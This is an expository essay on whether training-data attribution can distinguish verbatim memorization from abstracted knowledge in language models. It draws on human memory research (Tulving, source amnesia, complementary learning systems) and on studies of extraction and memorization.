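# Can training-data attribution tell verbatim recall from abstracted knowledge in language models?

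## What training-data attribution asks of a language model

Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much particular training texts contributed to a given behaviour of a language model. Developers build a language model, a program that continues text, by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts a very large collection of writing well. The finished model's output does not include references to that collection. Developers want to trace faulty answers to the data behind them, and writers whose work is in the collection want credit or payment.

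Suppose a language model's training documents include a notice from a sports club with the sentence "The code for locker 212 is 4071", and no other document mentions the code. When a user asks for the code, the model outputs 4071. When a user asks the same model for the capital of Poland, it outputs Warsaw, which thousands of its training documents state in various wordings. The locker is invented, but Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use the Warsaw fact in *Under the Influence* to illustrate the kind of fact they traced through small models.

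Only one training sentence could be the source of the model's answer about the locker code. Thousands could be the source of its answer about Warsaw, and it is far from obvious that the answer came from any particular one. The source of the Warsaw answer may also matter less. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, remark that common facts like "grass is green" need no attribution and newsworthy claims do, with a large gray area between them. By that standard, the Warsaw answer needs no source, but the owner of locker 212 has good reason to want one for the code.

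### What training does with a sentence

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the tokenizer that Sindlinger and colleagues used splits "only" into two tokens but keeps "even" as one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of Poland is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Warsaw". The model computes these probabilities using numbers called parameters, or weights, written $\theta$.

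The loss measures how bad a prediction was. For one token it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. Adding it up over the tokens of a training text $z$ gives the loss on that text, $\ell(z, \theta)$. The gradient of this loss, $\nabla \ell$, says how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. Training takes one piece of text after another and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

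$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla \ell(z_t, \theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. (Real training runs take each step on a batch of texts and rescale the gradients, which complicates the formula without changing the point.) After $T$ steps the parameters are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \ell(z_t, \theta_t)$$

and this sum is the reason the weights keep no record of sources. The locker notice adds a term and the Warsaw sentences add thousands, all to the same parameters, and a total does not reveal its terms. The terms also depend on each other, because each gradient depends on where the earlier steps left the parameters. A Warsaw sentence that arrives early may move the parameters a good deal. The same sentence near the end, when the model already predicts "Warsaw" with confidence, moves them hardly at all. So even a complete log of the steps would not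 settle what the model would have output without a given sentence.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full training data of one open model with 32 billion parameters contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 140 tokens per parameter.

Asking the model where it got a fact does not get around this, since the reply is another prediction from the same weights. People also hold most facts this way, as semantic memory, without an episodic memory of learning them. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) had to change the training itself to get usable citations. They trained a model to associate a unique identifier with the knowledge in each document, then to output the identifier of a supporting document on request. This worked on synthetic data, but a document that supports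 an answer is not necessarily one that changed the model.

### Contribution and corroboration

Researchers have used the word "attribution" for both relations, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguished in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. The query, $q$, is the output that needs explaining.

A source corroborates the query if its content supports it. Worledge and colleagues write this as a function that is 1 if the source corroborates and 0 if it does not. They allow several standards of support: the source contains the same words as the output, a valid paraphrase, or something from which the output logically follows. Corroboration does not depend on which model produced the answer, and the sources can lie entirely outside the training data.

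A source contributes to a model if it made a difference compared with a model trained without that source. The score runs from 0 to 1. Only training texts can contribute, and the same text's contribution can differ between models.

Attribution can either compare the loss on the original output or check whether the new model's output still supports the original one. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "3,475 kilometers" when a user asks for the diameter of the moon. If the model would answer "3,475,000 meters" without some source, that source contributed nothing by the second method, because the claim is the same. If the model would instead answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source did contribute. The loss could change in both cases.

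An atlas printed after training ended corroborates the model's answer, Warsaw, but contributed nothing to it. A sentence in the training data can contribute almost as little, because the model would still output Warsaw if one of the thousands of sentences stating the fact were deleted.

There is some evidence that the reverse case is common. For models trained on Wikipedia, Sindlinger and colleagues inspected the ten sentences that an attribution method scored as most influential for each fact. Only 19% named both entities in the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and 66% named just one. A sentence that mentions Warsaw but not Poland cannot support the answer, but it can make the word "Warsaw" more probable in general. The scores are estimates, though, and part of the pattern looks like an artefact. About 22% of the sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October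 23." The researchers explain these by a normalisation that inflates a single mention in a very short text.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) studied the same gap in a larger model, with 8 billion parameters. They gave the finished model one more training step on a chosen sentence and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Sentences that human-readable annotations marked as stating the fact raised it by 0.52% on average. The sentences that their own method, TrackStar, ranked highest raised it by 0.90%, whether or not they stated the fact. This extra step measures what a sentence adds after training, which may differ a lot from what it added the first time. Still, some individual cases are hard to dismiss. For a query about a Dutch speaker's native language, the top passage said that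 he was born in Amsterdam but didn't mention his language.

Searching for matching words does not establish whether training text caused an output or supports it. OLMoTrace finds stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in its training data, and takes about 4.5 seconds per response. Worledge and colleagues accept an exact match as one form of corroboration, but Liu and colleagues, who built OLMoTrace, warn users not to treat its matches as either causes or support. The warning seems right, since the words "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" also occur in "It is a myth that Warsaw is the capital of Poland", which denies the claim.

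### Leave-one-out and group effects

Training-data attribution concerns contribution, and the standard way to define contribution is by retraining. Let $D$ be the training data, $\theta_D$ the parameters that result from training on it, and $f(\theta)$ some measure of the behaviour in question, usually the loss on the query. The leave-one-out effect of a training item $z$ is the change in that measure if developers retrained the model without $z$:

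$$\Delta(z) = f(\theta_{D \setminus \{z\}}) - f(\theta_D)$$

The group effect of a set of items $S$ is the change if they retrained without the whole set:

$$\Delta(S) = f(\theta_{D \setminus S}) - f(\theta_D)$$

When the effect is measured by loss, a positive value means that the removed text had supported the output. To illustrate how the two examples differ, suppose 5,000 sentences state the Warsaw fact.

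| Query | Text removed | Probability of the answer | Loss | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locker code | none | 0.6 | 0.51 | – |
| Locker code | the one notice | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 8.70 |
| Capital of Poland | none | 0.98 | 0.02 | – |
| Capital of Poland | one sentence | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Capital of Poland | all 5,000 sentences | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.98 |

Without the notice, the model can do no better than chance among the ten thousand possible four-digit locker codes. The leave-one-out effect and the group effect are equal for the locker because the group has one member. For Warsaw, the 5,000 leave-one-out effects add up to 0.1 and the group effect is 2.98, because the model can do without any one sentence as long as the others remain.

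The common practice of scoring a group of training items by summing its members' scores fails whenever the items overlap. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which adding two near-duplicates to the training data has about the same effect as adding one. Heo and colleagues trace the additivity of the scores to the approximation behind them; retraining itself is not additive.

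Training text can also have a negative effect on a model's answers. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences behind many facts and retrained, the new model correctly answered some questions that the original had got wrong. They attribute this to the removal of wrong answers that had been competing with the right ones. For example, sentences about Poland's capital, Warsaw, could lead the model to give the wrong capital for the Czech Republic, and removing them could let it answer "Prague".

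In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish removing a document from giving it slightly more or less weight, and from replacing one mixture of data with another. They insist that an estimate for one of these changes does not carry over to the others. The distinction matters in practice because almost nobody has the computing power to measure the effects of removal directly. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution methods, measured them for 50 training sequences out of 1,024. Two training runs on the same data can differ by chance, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds. For each seed they trained one model on the full data and 50 models that each lacked one sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs. For the open model above, even one retraining per document would mean 3.2 billion retrainings. Most methods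 therefore estimate the effect without retraining, often with an influence function, a formula for what a slight change in one item's weight would do.

### Tokens, sentences, documents and sets

The definitions leave open what counts as an item. *A Survey of Data Attribution*, by Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), covers units ranging from single tokens to training samples, groups of samples and entire domains. Sindlinger and colleagues scored sentences. Chang and colleagues scored passages of up to 2,048 tokens and had trouble with long, repetitive ones, which can score highly because they contain many faintly relevant lines. For one query to which the model wrongly answered "English", a high-ranking passage was little more than the notice "Sorry, this entry is only available in English", repeated with other languages mixed in.

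The usefulness of attribution can depend on the unit of text it works with. Matlin and colleagues recount an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output in a small model. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by 10% at most. When the experimenters instead worked with tokens and penalised toxic clusters that made up about 2% of the data, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. A penalty during training is a different intervention from deletion, so the change of unit may not explain the whole difference. But toxic wording sat in small patches of otherwise harmless documents, and a document's score combined the two.

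For the locker code, a sentence and a document work equally well as the unit, because only the notice states the code. If three websites had copied the notice, the leave-one-out effect of each copy could be almost zero, and the effect would appear only when all the copies were left out together.

### Wording or content, one source or many

Verbatim recall is when a model reproduces the exact or nearly exact wording of a text because it was trained on that text. Abstracted knowledge is the facts, rules and skills that a model can use in new wording without relying on recall of any one passage. Telling the two apart is still unsolved, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the difference between memorization and useful generalization among the field's open questions.

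Part of the difficulty is that the contrast between verbatim recall and abstracted knowledge conflates the form of what the model retained with the number of its sources. Exact wording need not come from a single document. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied passages for which a model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Most of these were texts with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences. Others followed a pattern so regular, like a run of ascending numbers, that a model could complete them without having seen them in training. The rest were rare texts without such a pattern, and their share rose from 4.49% in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. Even these may have had several sources, since many were legal or liturgical passages, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions.

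Knowing that a model has kept the content of a text does not show how many sources that content came from either. Suppose a user asks how to open locker 212 and the model outputs "Try 4071". The model has kept the content of the notice without its wording, but all of that content came from one document, so the answer does not fit comfortably under either "verbatim recall" or "abstracted knowledge". Whether a model kept the wording or the content and whether it drew on one source or many are therefore independent questions.

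## How people keep facts and lose their source

Most people who know that Warsaw is the capital of Poland cannot say when or from whom they learned it. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished semantic memory from what he called episodic memory. Episodic memory covers events in one's own life, such as a particular geography lesson. Semantic memory is organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules, which people hold without recalling how they learned it.

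Renoult and Rugg's *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* traces how Tulving's view of the distinction changed. At first he offered it as a way of sorting memories and made no strong claim that the mind contains two separate systems. By 1983 he claimed that each system could work without the other, though he thought that in practice they interact nearly all the time. He also broadened his definition of semantic memory from knowledge of language to general knowledge of the world.

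In his 1972 definition, Tulving held that semantic memory contains no record of how a person acquired its contents. An experimenter who gives people a list of words can compare it with what they recall, but nobody has a list of everything a person ever heard about Warsaw. Renoult and Rugg think this is still broadly true, except in experiments that teach people new concepts. Some of those experiments found that people could learn a new word from a single encounter. For an open language model, the full list exists as its training data, but as with people, there is no record of which items produced which knowledge.

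### Remembering and knowing

A correct answer does not show which kind of memory produced it. Someone who has just studied a list containing the word "legend" may recall seeing the word there, or it may just come to mind. In 1985 Tulving proposed a test in which people report, after each answer, whether they remember the occasion, in the sense of mentally going back to it, or just know the answer.

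Conway, Gardiner and colleagues used this test in the classroom in *Changes in memory awareness during learning* (1997). First-year psychology students took a multiple-choice exam after each of four lecture courses and three laboratory courses in research methods, and later took a second exam on one of the lecture courses. They marked each answer as "remember", "just know", a feeling of familiarity, or a guess. After the lecture courses, students with higher marks gave more "remember" answers than other students did. After the methods courses, they gave more "just know" answers. The delayed exam on the lecture course also set them apart by their "just know" answers rather than their "remember" answers.

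Conway and colleagues took this as a sign that the students' knowledge was changing from episodic to semantic. Simple forgetting could also explain the result from the delayed examination, because the best students had the most remembered occasions to lose. It explains the methods courses less well, because the pattern appeared there without the extra delay. *Memory awareness and schematization* (2001), a later study of university students, also found the shift to knowing in a methods course but not in a lecture course, so the methods result looks firmer. A likely reason for the shift is that students in a laboratory course use the same few ideas repeatedly, so no single class stands out as the place where they learned them.

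### Losing the source of a single fact

Amnesia, like repetition, can leave a person with a fact but no memory of its source, which is called source amnesia. In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède read a story to a patient with severe amnesia. A few minutes later she could give details of it, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and thought the details had crossed her mind by chance.

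Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, turned such observations into an experiment. Two experimenters sat at opposite ends of a table and told people invented facts, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. Since the facts were false, nobody could have learned them anywhere else. The researchers mixed in questions with well-known answers, so that "I read it in a newspaper" would sometimes be a sensible reply. They could then separate what they called source forgetting, in which a person named the wrong experimenter, from source amnesia, in which a person did not realise that either experimenter had supplied the fact.

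The task was far too easy for healthy people at short delays, so 24 students learned a longer list and took the test after twenty minutes or a week. Eight patients with severe memory disorders were asked each question again after only one or four other questions. The last three columns below are shares of the facts that people recalled correctly.

| Group | Facts recalled | Right experimenter | Wrong experimenter | Neither experimenter |
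|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, after seconds or minutes | 30% | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Students, after twenty minutes | 55% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students, after a week | 31% | 58% | 36% | 6% |

After a week the students recalled about as many facts as the patients did. The students forgot who had spoken, but they rarely forgot the whole episode. One patient correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats and said she had read it in a newspaper article. More often the patients said they had guessed or worked out the answer.

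A generally weak memory therefore does not seem to explain source amnesia. Among the patients, source amnesia correlated with poor scores on two tests sensitive to frontal-lobe damage (0.74), but there were only eight patients, and the researchers looked for the correlation only afterwards. They also concede that students might show as much source amnesia if tested after months or years. Few adults, for example, remember who first told them that George Washington was the first president of the United States.

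This experiment is useful for attribution because every fact had exactly one source. The patients' answers looked like general knowledge, and some patients thought they were, but each came from a single statement made minutes earlier. Failing to remember the source of an answer is therefore not evidence that it came from many sources.

Even healthy people have to infer where a memory came from, according to the leading account, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*. As *Monitoring what is real* summarises it, memories have no labels that name their origin, and people work out the origin from what the memory is like. Someone who recalls the sound of a news story but no pictures, for example, will conclude that it was on the radio. *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* (Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann, 2024) reports that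 judging a memory's source takes fuller information than recognising something as familiar. This fits the students who knew the fact but named the wrong experimenter.

People also use plausibility to infer where a claim came from. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of people who credit a claim to a left-wing newspaper because it matches the newspaper's politics. They can do this without remembering having read the claim, and they will usually be right as long as newspapers print what people expect of them.

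### How events become facts

Psychologists disagree about what happens in semanticization, the change from episodic to semantic memory. The disagreement is partly about the hippocampus, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, and the neocortex, the brain's large folded outer layer.

Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022), in *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, describe the older view, standard consolidation. On this view, many neurons across the neocortex are active together during an event. The hippocampus binds them into one memory and acts as an index to it, so that a cue can later bring back the whole pattern. Each time the pattern comes back, the links among the neocortical neurons grow stronger, until the neocortex can retrieve the memory without the hippocampus. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus can erase memories from the preceding 3 to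 11 years but spare older ones.

Standard consolidation theory, however, describes where memories are stored and does little to explain why they lose their source. In this theory, facts and events go through the same process, and an old memory of an event keeps its details after it moves.

In 1997 Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed multiple trace theory as an alternative. They argued that a detailed memory of an event always needs the hippocampus, however old the memory is. Each time a person recalls the event, the hippocampus adds another trace of it, and the neocortex gradually learns what the traces have in common, which becomes a fact separate from any particular event. Moscovitch and Gilboa cite patients with hippocampal damage who lost the detail of events from their whole lives but kept much of their general knowledge, and brain scans in which the hippocampus was active during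 the recall of specific events from any period. Larry Squire and others dispute this reading of the evidence, and Moscovitch is defending a theory he helped propose. The patients also lost some general knowledge, since sensitive tests find gaps in their vocabulary and their knowledge of geography.

Trace transformation theory grew out of multiple trace theory. In this account, a gist-like version of a memory develops in the neocortex, while the detailed version may survive in the hippocampus. The two can coexist, and the cue and the task determine which one a person uses.

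Experiments with pictures support the idea that memories lose detail over time and keep the gist. Dandolo and Schwabe (2018), in *Time-dependent memory transformation along the hippocampal anterior–posterior axis*, showed 48 people 60 pictures, then tested half the people after a day and the rest after 28 days. The 28-day group wrongly thought they had seen almost 25% of new pictures that shared the gist of an old one, compared with 5% of unrelated new pictures. But pictures with the same gist also tend to look alike, so people might only have forgotten what the originals looked like.

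In *Time-dependent memory transformation in hippocampus and neocortex is semantic in nature*, Krenz, Alink and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of meaning and appearance on memory separately. For each picture, they found one new picture with a similar meaning, one with a similar look and one with neither. In their example, a row of hire bikes is matched with hire bikes in another city and with a supermarket display of bottled water that looks similar. They tested 52 people, one group after one day and the other after 28 days. The one-day group correctly recognised 92% of the old pictures, and the 28-day group 76%. Of the new pictures that people wrongly accepted after 28 days, 53% resembled an old one in meaning, 23% resembled one in look, and 24% were unrelated. Looking like an old picture made no measurable difference to how often a new one was accepted.

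### Why a brain might need two learning systems

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly drew on artificial neural networks to offer a reason why the brain would have two learning systems, in their theory of complementary learning systems. Suppose a network has learned about many birds and fish, and now has to learn that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. If it trains on the penguin alone, it learns quickly but damages what it had learned about other birds, because the same weights serve all of them. If the penguin comes up now and then among the other animals, which researchers call interleaving, the network learns about it slowly and keeps what it knew about the others.

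The brain can't rely on experiences recurring in an order suitable for learning. In the theory, the hippocampus therefore stores each experience quickly, in patterns that overlap little. Later it replays the experiences to the neocortex, mixed with others. The neocortex changes a little with each replay and gradually builds up what the experiences have in common.

Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, asked how much of its contents the hippocampus should pass on. Their model has three parts. A "teacher" stands for the environment and produces an outcome $y$ from a set of inputs $x$:

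$$y = \bar{w} \cdot x + \varepsilon$$

The weights $\bar{w}$ represent the regular part of the world, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. A "notebook", standing for the hippocampus, stores each example immediately, including its noise. A "student", standing for the neocortex, predicts $y$ as $w \cdot x$. As the notebook replays the examples, the student adjusts its weights $w$ in small gradient descent steps, much as in language model training.

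The student can aim at either of two goals. For memory, it should make the error small on the $P$ examples it has had. For generalization, it should make the error small on average over all the examples the teacher might produce:

$$E_{\text{memory}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left(y_p - w \cdot x_p\right)^2 \qquad E_{\text{general}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(y - w \cdot x\right)^2\right]$$

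With no noise, more replay reduced both errors. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, replay first reduced the generalization error and then raised it, because the student began to learn the noise in the particular examples. When the noise was twenty times as strong as the signal, any replay could make generalization worse. Sun and colleagues conclude that the brain should transfer a memory only as far as this helps with new cases, and leave the rest in the notebook. One way to find the stopping point is to hold back about a tenth of the stored examples and stop the replay when the student's errors on them begin to rise.

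This would explain why some memories seem to depend on the hippocampus for life. On this account, whether a memory moves to the neocortex depends on its predictability rather than its age. The capital of Poland fits with much else that a person hears, so it should move. A locker code would probably stay in the hippocampus, because nothing else helps to predict it. Still, the paper uses a simple linear network to derive what an efficient brain ought to do. The brain would also need some way to judge how predictable its experiences are, and simulations can only show that workable ways exist.

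### Separate traces behind general knowledge

In Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory, a person who reads a sentence stores two traces in parallel: a verbatim trace of the exact words and a gist trace of the meaning. The gist trace does not develop out of the verbatim trace, whereas in the accounts of semanticization above, general knowledge develops later, out of events. People also tend to lose access to the verbatim trace sooner. Brainerd and Reyna use this theory to explain a well-known error with word lists. People who hear "bed", "rest", "awake" and "dream" often insist later that they also heard "sleep", which was not on the list but fits its gist.

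Fuzzy-trace theory can also explain the picture experiments. If people store both traces on the first day and the detailed one fades, they will accept pictures with the right meaning after 28 days. The error rates alone are not enough to tell whether people have one memory that changes or two that fade at different speeds.

Douglas Hintzman was more sceptical still. Hintzman (1984), in *Episodic versus semantic memory*, asked in his subtitle whether the time of Tulving's distinction had already "come – and gone". His computer model MINERVA 2 stores only individual experiences and has no general knowledge in it at all. Each experience leaves its own trace $T_i$, a list of features that are each $+1$, $-1$ or, if unknown, $0$. A cue $P$ is a list of the same kind. The model compares the cue with every trace at once and gives each trace an activation $A_i$, the cube of its similarity to the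 cue:

$$A_i = \left(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_j P_j T_{ij}\right)^3$$

Here $N_i$ counts every feature except those that are zero in both the cue and the trace. Cubing makes close matches count for much more than loose ones. The sum of the activations, $\sum_i A_i$, is the strength of the memory's response and represents how familiar the cue feels. The content of the response is the sum of the traces, each multiplied by its activation.

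Suppose someone has met five terriers, each described by ten features. A typical terrier would have $+1$ on all ten, but the person has never met one, because each of the five differs from it on two features. No two of the dogs differ on the same feature.

| Cue | Traces in memory | Strength of response | Content of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical terrier | all five | 1.080 | typical terrier |
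| First terrier | all five | 1.032 | first terrier |
| Typical terrier | all but the first | 0.864 | typical terrier |
| First terrier | all but the first | 0.032 | typical terrier, very faintly |

The typical terrier produces a slightly stronger response than a stored terrier, even though it was never stored itself. Each of the five traces matches it fairly well (a similarity of 0.6, and so an activation of 0.216), and their individual differences cancel out. When the cue is the first terrier, its own trace has an activation of 1, and the other four contribute 0.008 each. So the same store returns something close to an exact copy for one cue and an abstraction for another. Hintzman's simulations also reproduced the experimental finding that people's memory for examples they studied fades faster than their memory for a typical pattern they never saw.

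Removing traces from MINERVA 2 gives the same results as removing training texts in the locker and Warsaw examples. Removing the first terrier's trace erases the memory of that dog, but the idea of a typical terrier remains after any one trace is removed. This idea behaves like knowledge without a source, but it consists only of five separate traces, each of which contributes exactly a fifth of the response. Someone who saw only the answers could not distinguish this memory from one that had stored the typical terrier and discarded the examples.

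MINERVA 2 adds up its traces at the moment of recall and keeps each one, so anyone can see how much each trace contributed. A language model also adds up the effects of its texts, but it does so in its weights during training, without keeping a separate record of each text's effect.

### Whether there are two kinds of memory at all

Gentry and Buckner (2024) argue in *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory* that episodic memory (of events) and semantic memory (of facts) shade into each other so thoroughly that any line between them is arbitrary. If memories of events gradually turn into memories of facts, many memories must be partway between the two. A memory of the traditional family holiday dinner, for example, may feel like being there without belonging to any particular year. People also reconstruct events partly from general knowledge, such as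 what a cake is and what happens at birthdays.

Content does not separate episodic memory from general knowledge either. "Columbus sailed the ocean blue in 1492" includes what happened, where and when, but nobody alive remembers the event. Tulving relied on the feeling of reliving the past, and on brain damage that harms one kind of memory and spares the other. Gentry and Buckner answer that the damage is never so selective. Patients who have supposedly lost only episodic memory also have subtle problems with facts, and patients who are losing their general knowledge have some trouble remembering events. Gentry and Buckner also cite an argument that remember/know answers only reflect how familiar something is, which would also weaken the classroom results.

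Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues, however, described young people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life. They could hardly recall the events of a day, but they had learned to read and had picked up a fairly normal stock of facts at school. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) took this to support the view that people can acquire facts independently of episodic memory. If so, semanticization is not the only route to general knowledge.

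Rubin (2021) describes memories by their positions on three independent dimensions. Two of these are whether the memory is explicit and whether the person constructs a scene with the specific context of an event. This seems a better model for attribution research than sorting memories into two kinds, because the form of what a language model retained and the number of its sources can also vary independently. The effect of removing a text is also a matter of degree, so attribution does not need a sharp line between two kinds of memory.

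### How far the comparison with language models goes

Researchers have borrowed Tulving's distinction to define memorization in language models. The comparison with human memory is closest for training, which resembles slow learning in the neocortex. Each training step changes the weights a little, and developers mix texts from many sources, so the Warsaw sentences appear among millions of others, like the penguin among the other animals. *Memory in humans and deep language models* (Raccah, Chen et al., 2022) describes a network's knowledge as implicit in its parameters, and such storage has no more room for a list of sources than semantic memory does. When a user asks a model where it learned something, the reply may also name whatever source is plausible, as people do in the newspaper case.

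People and language models may also both learn more from surprising text. A training text that the model already predicts well hardly changes the weights. Raccah and colleagues used data from 100 people, half of whom had heard a story, who guessed its words one at a time from the ten words before. The less predictable a word was, as measured by GPT-2, an early language model, the more having heard the story helped. The relation was weak, with predictability accounting for 17% of the variation. Part of it may be trivial, since people can guess a predictable word without having heard the story.

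The comparison fails for the hippocampus because a standard language model has no second, fast store. It can use the text of the current conversation, but that text leaves no trace in its weights. In the terms of Sun and colleagues, it is a student without a notebook. To recall the locker code, it must store the code in the same weights as everything else, whereas a brain could store it separately. A language model therefore mixes exact copies with general knowledge in a way that complementary learning systems would avoid.

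Developers can give a model a store of documents to look up as it answers. *GENESIS* (D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues, 2026) builds the episodic part of its simulated memory this way, and its entries can include the time of each experience. But Raccah and colleagues warn that such stores do not map cleanly onto the types of human memory, since a store of encyclopedia articles is closer to semantic memory and a store of past examples is closer to episodic memory. A system can report which document it looked up, but it is difficult to attribute the knowledge in its weights.

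Language models also lack replay, since they do not revisit earlier texts on their own and learn from them. A model trains on the same text more than once only if the data contain copies or the developers go through the data again. Once training ends, its weights stay the same however often users ask about Warsaw, whereas recalling an event can change a person's memory of it.

Finally, a language model learns about events from texts, without experiencing them. A model trained on a report of a football match did not attend the match, so it is a mistake to equate verbatim recall with episodic memory. Someone who has known a prayer since childhood can recite every word without remembering ever learning it, while someone else may vividly remember a conversation but be unable to repeat a sentence of it. A language model that reproduces a software licence word for word is much more like the person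 reciting the prayer.

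## When reproducing a text shows that a model memorized it

A language model can reproduce a training text without having memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, gave a model the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries and asked it to repeat them exactly. The model succeeded with 70.1% of the entries it had trained on and 70.6% of entries from after its training. It was copying from the prompt, which someone who tested only the training entries could have mistaken for memorization.

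To test for verbatim recall, researchers split a training text into a prefix $p$ and the suffix $s$ that follows it, give the model $p$, and check whether it outputs $s$ exactly or nearly exactly. This only requires being able to run the model. Showing that training on the text caused the output is harder, because the model might have produced the same words anyway. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that asks for $2^{100}$ and states the 31-digit answer. A model that had learned arithmetic could answer correctly without having seen that text.

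Researchers call a text a member if it was in the training data and a non-member otherwise. Extraction means getting a model to output a text that it memorized in training.

### Prefixes and suffixes

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) set out what became the standard way to measure extraction. They took a passage from the training data, gave the model everything but the last 50 tokens, and counted the passage as extractable if the model produced those 50 tokens exactly. The model used greedy decoding, meaning it always output the most probable next token. Fifty tokens came to about 25 words, more than a typical English sentence.

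Carlini and colleagues applied this to the GPT-Neo models, whose training data are public. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Passages with more copies in the data were extractable more often. The model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the passages after a prefix of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450, so a model can have memorized a passage and still fail to produce it after a short prefix. These rates don't apply to the training data as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose many heavily duplicated passages.

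Carlini and colleagues also tested GPT-2, which was trained on different data, to estimate how many passages a model could complete without memorizing them. GPT-2 completed about 6%, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. However, GPT-2 was also trained on web pages and could have seen some of the passages.

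Greedy decoding gives a yes or no for each passage and misses some near successes. In one example from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), the greedy output matched the first 36 tokens of the suffix, then went wrong because the correct next token was only the second most probable. Given that token, the model would have got the rest right. Many products instead pick each token at random according to its probability. Sampled this way, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

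That chance is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each given everything before it:

$$P(s \mid p) = \prod_t P(s_t \mid p, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

Researchers can directly calculate $P$, the probability that the model outputs the suffix in one attempt, without waiting for the suffix to appear. The probability that it appears at least once in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1 - P)^n$. For the passage above, that probability reaches 95% after 17 attempts.

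Hayes and colleagues applied this to 10,000 emails in the training data of the language model Pythia 2.8B. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes, but 9.04% could appear given enough attempts. A model making that many attempts might also produce an email by luck, so they ran the same test on 10,000 emails it had not trained on. At 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones.

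A near-verbatim version of the measurement also counts suffixes that differ from the original by a few tokens. Its result is the combined probability of all those suffixes. Because there are far too many to add up, the method in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives a lower bound. This version still allows only small changes of wording, so it would not count the answer "Try 4071" as a match for the locker notice.

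### Passages that survive deletion

An exact match of 50 tokens seems too long for luck, so people often take one as proof that the text was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by deleting texts and retraining. (They are not the team behind OLMoTrace.)

Researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

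Deleting exact copies leaves near-copies in place, so Liu and colleagues also tried stricter filters. They counted a passage as a member of the training data if any training text shared $n$ consecutive tokens with it. At $n = 50$, only exact copies count. At $n = 5$, they deleted every stretch of training text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, and the new model completed only about 1% of the passages.

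Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for a few randomly chosen surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one. As the filter became stricter, the surviving passages shifted from texts such as famous quotations to patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model arriving at a passage creatively.

In another experiment, they trained existing models a little further on altered copies of recent texts, such as a blog post about a quantum computing chip. No altered copy shared a long run of tokens with the original, yet many of the models could then complete it. Under the $n$-token definition, the post was not in the training data, even though the altered copies clearly contained its information.

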